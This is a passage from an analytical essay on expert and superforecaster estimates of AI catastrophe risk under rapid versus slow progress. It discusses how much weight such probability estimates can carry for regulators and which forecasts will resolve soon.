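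LEAP's median expert expected five times as much risk by 2100 in the rapid world as in the slow one. If slow progress only postponed the same dangers by ten or twenty years, much of that gap should have closed by then, so delay alone doesn't fully explain the forecasts. Experts may think that AI progressing slowly in 2030 might never reach the same capabilities, or that extra years of preparation would give lasting protection. These explanations lead to different policies, because a government that slows AI gains little from the delay unless it uses the time to prepare.

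Faster progress might also help defenders, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines or AI safety. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill 10% of the population. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension doesn't count towards that forecast, because the models were already public, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

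### Whether the estimates can carry any weight

Critics can accept that having less time to adapt is bad and still reject these estimates. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and the tournament's short-term results didn't show whose view of long-term risk to trust. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference even though the event was only a few years away. On this view, multiplying a careful capability forecast by such a number gives a result that is no better than a guess.

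Carlsmith argues that people's actions amount to bets about the future whether or not they write down a probability. He gives numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" leaves readers unsure whether they disagree. These are reasons to state an estimate, but they don't make it accurate. If one expensive policy is worthwhile at a risk of 1% and another at 3%, a regulator shouldn't choose between them based on LEAP's medians, since a different question format might move those medians by more than two percentage points.

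The direction of the effect has better support than its size. LEAP's experts expected more risk under rapid progress at every date, and the optimists and pessimists among them gave the same reason. The forecasters of biological risk also raised their estimates when they assumed that AI gave novices more help. A regulator can use the direction of the effect to decide which capabilities to test for, even if it doesn't trust the percentages.

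Some related forecasts will also resolve fairly soon. LEAP's median expert gave the smaller AI disaster a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. A new version of the laboratory trial could be ready sooner. Forecasters expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI's help in 2026, and the new trial would show whether the share is now higher.
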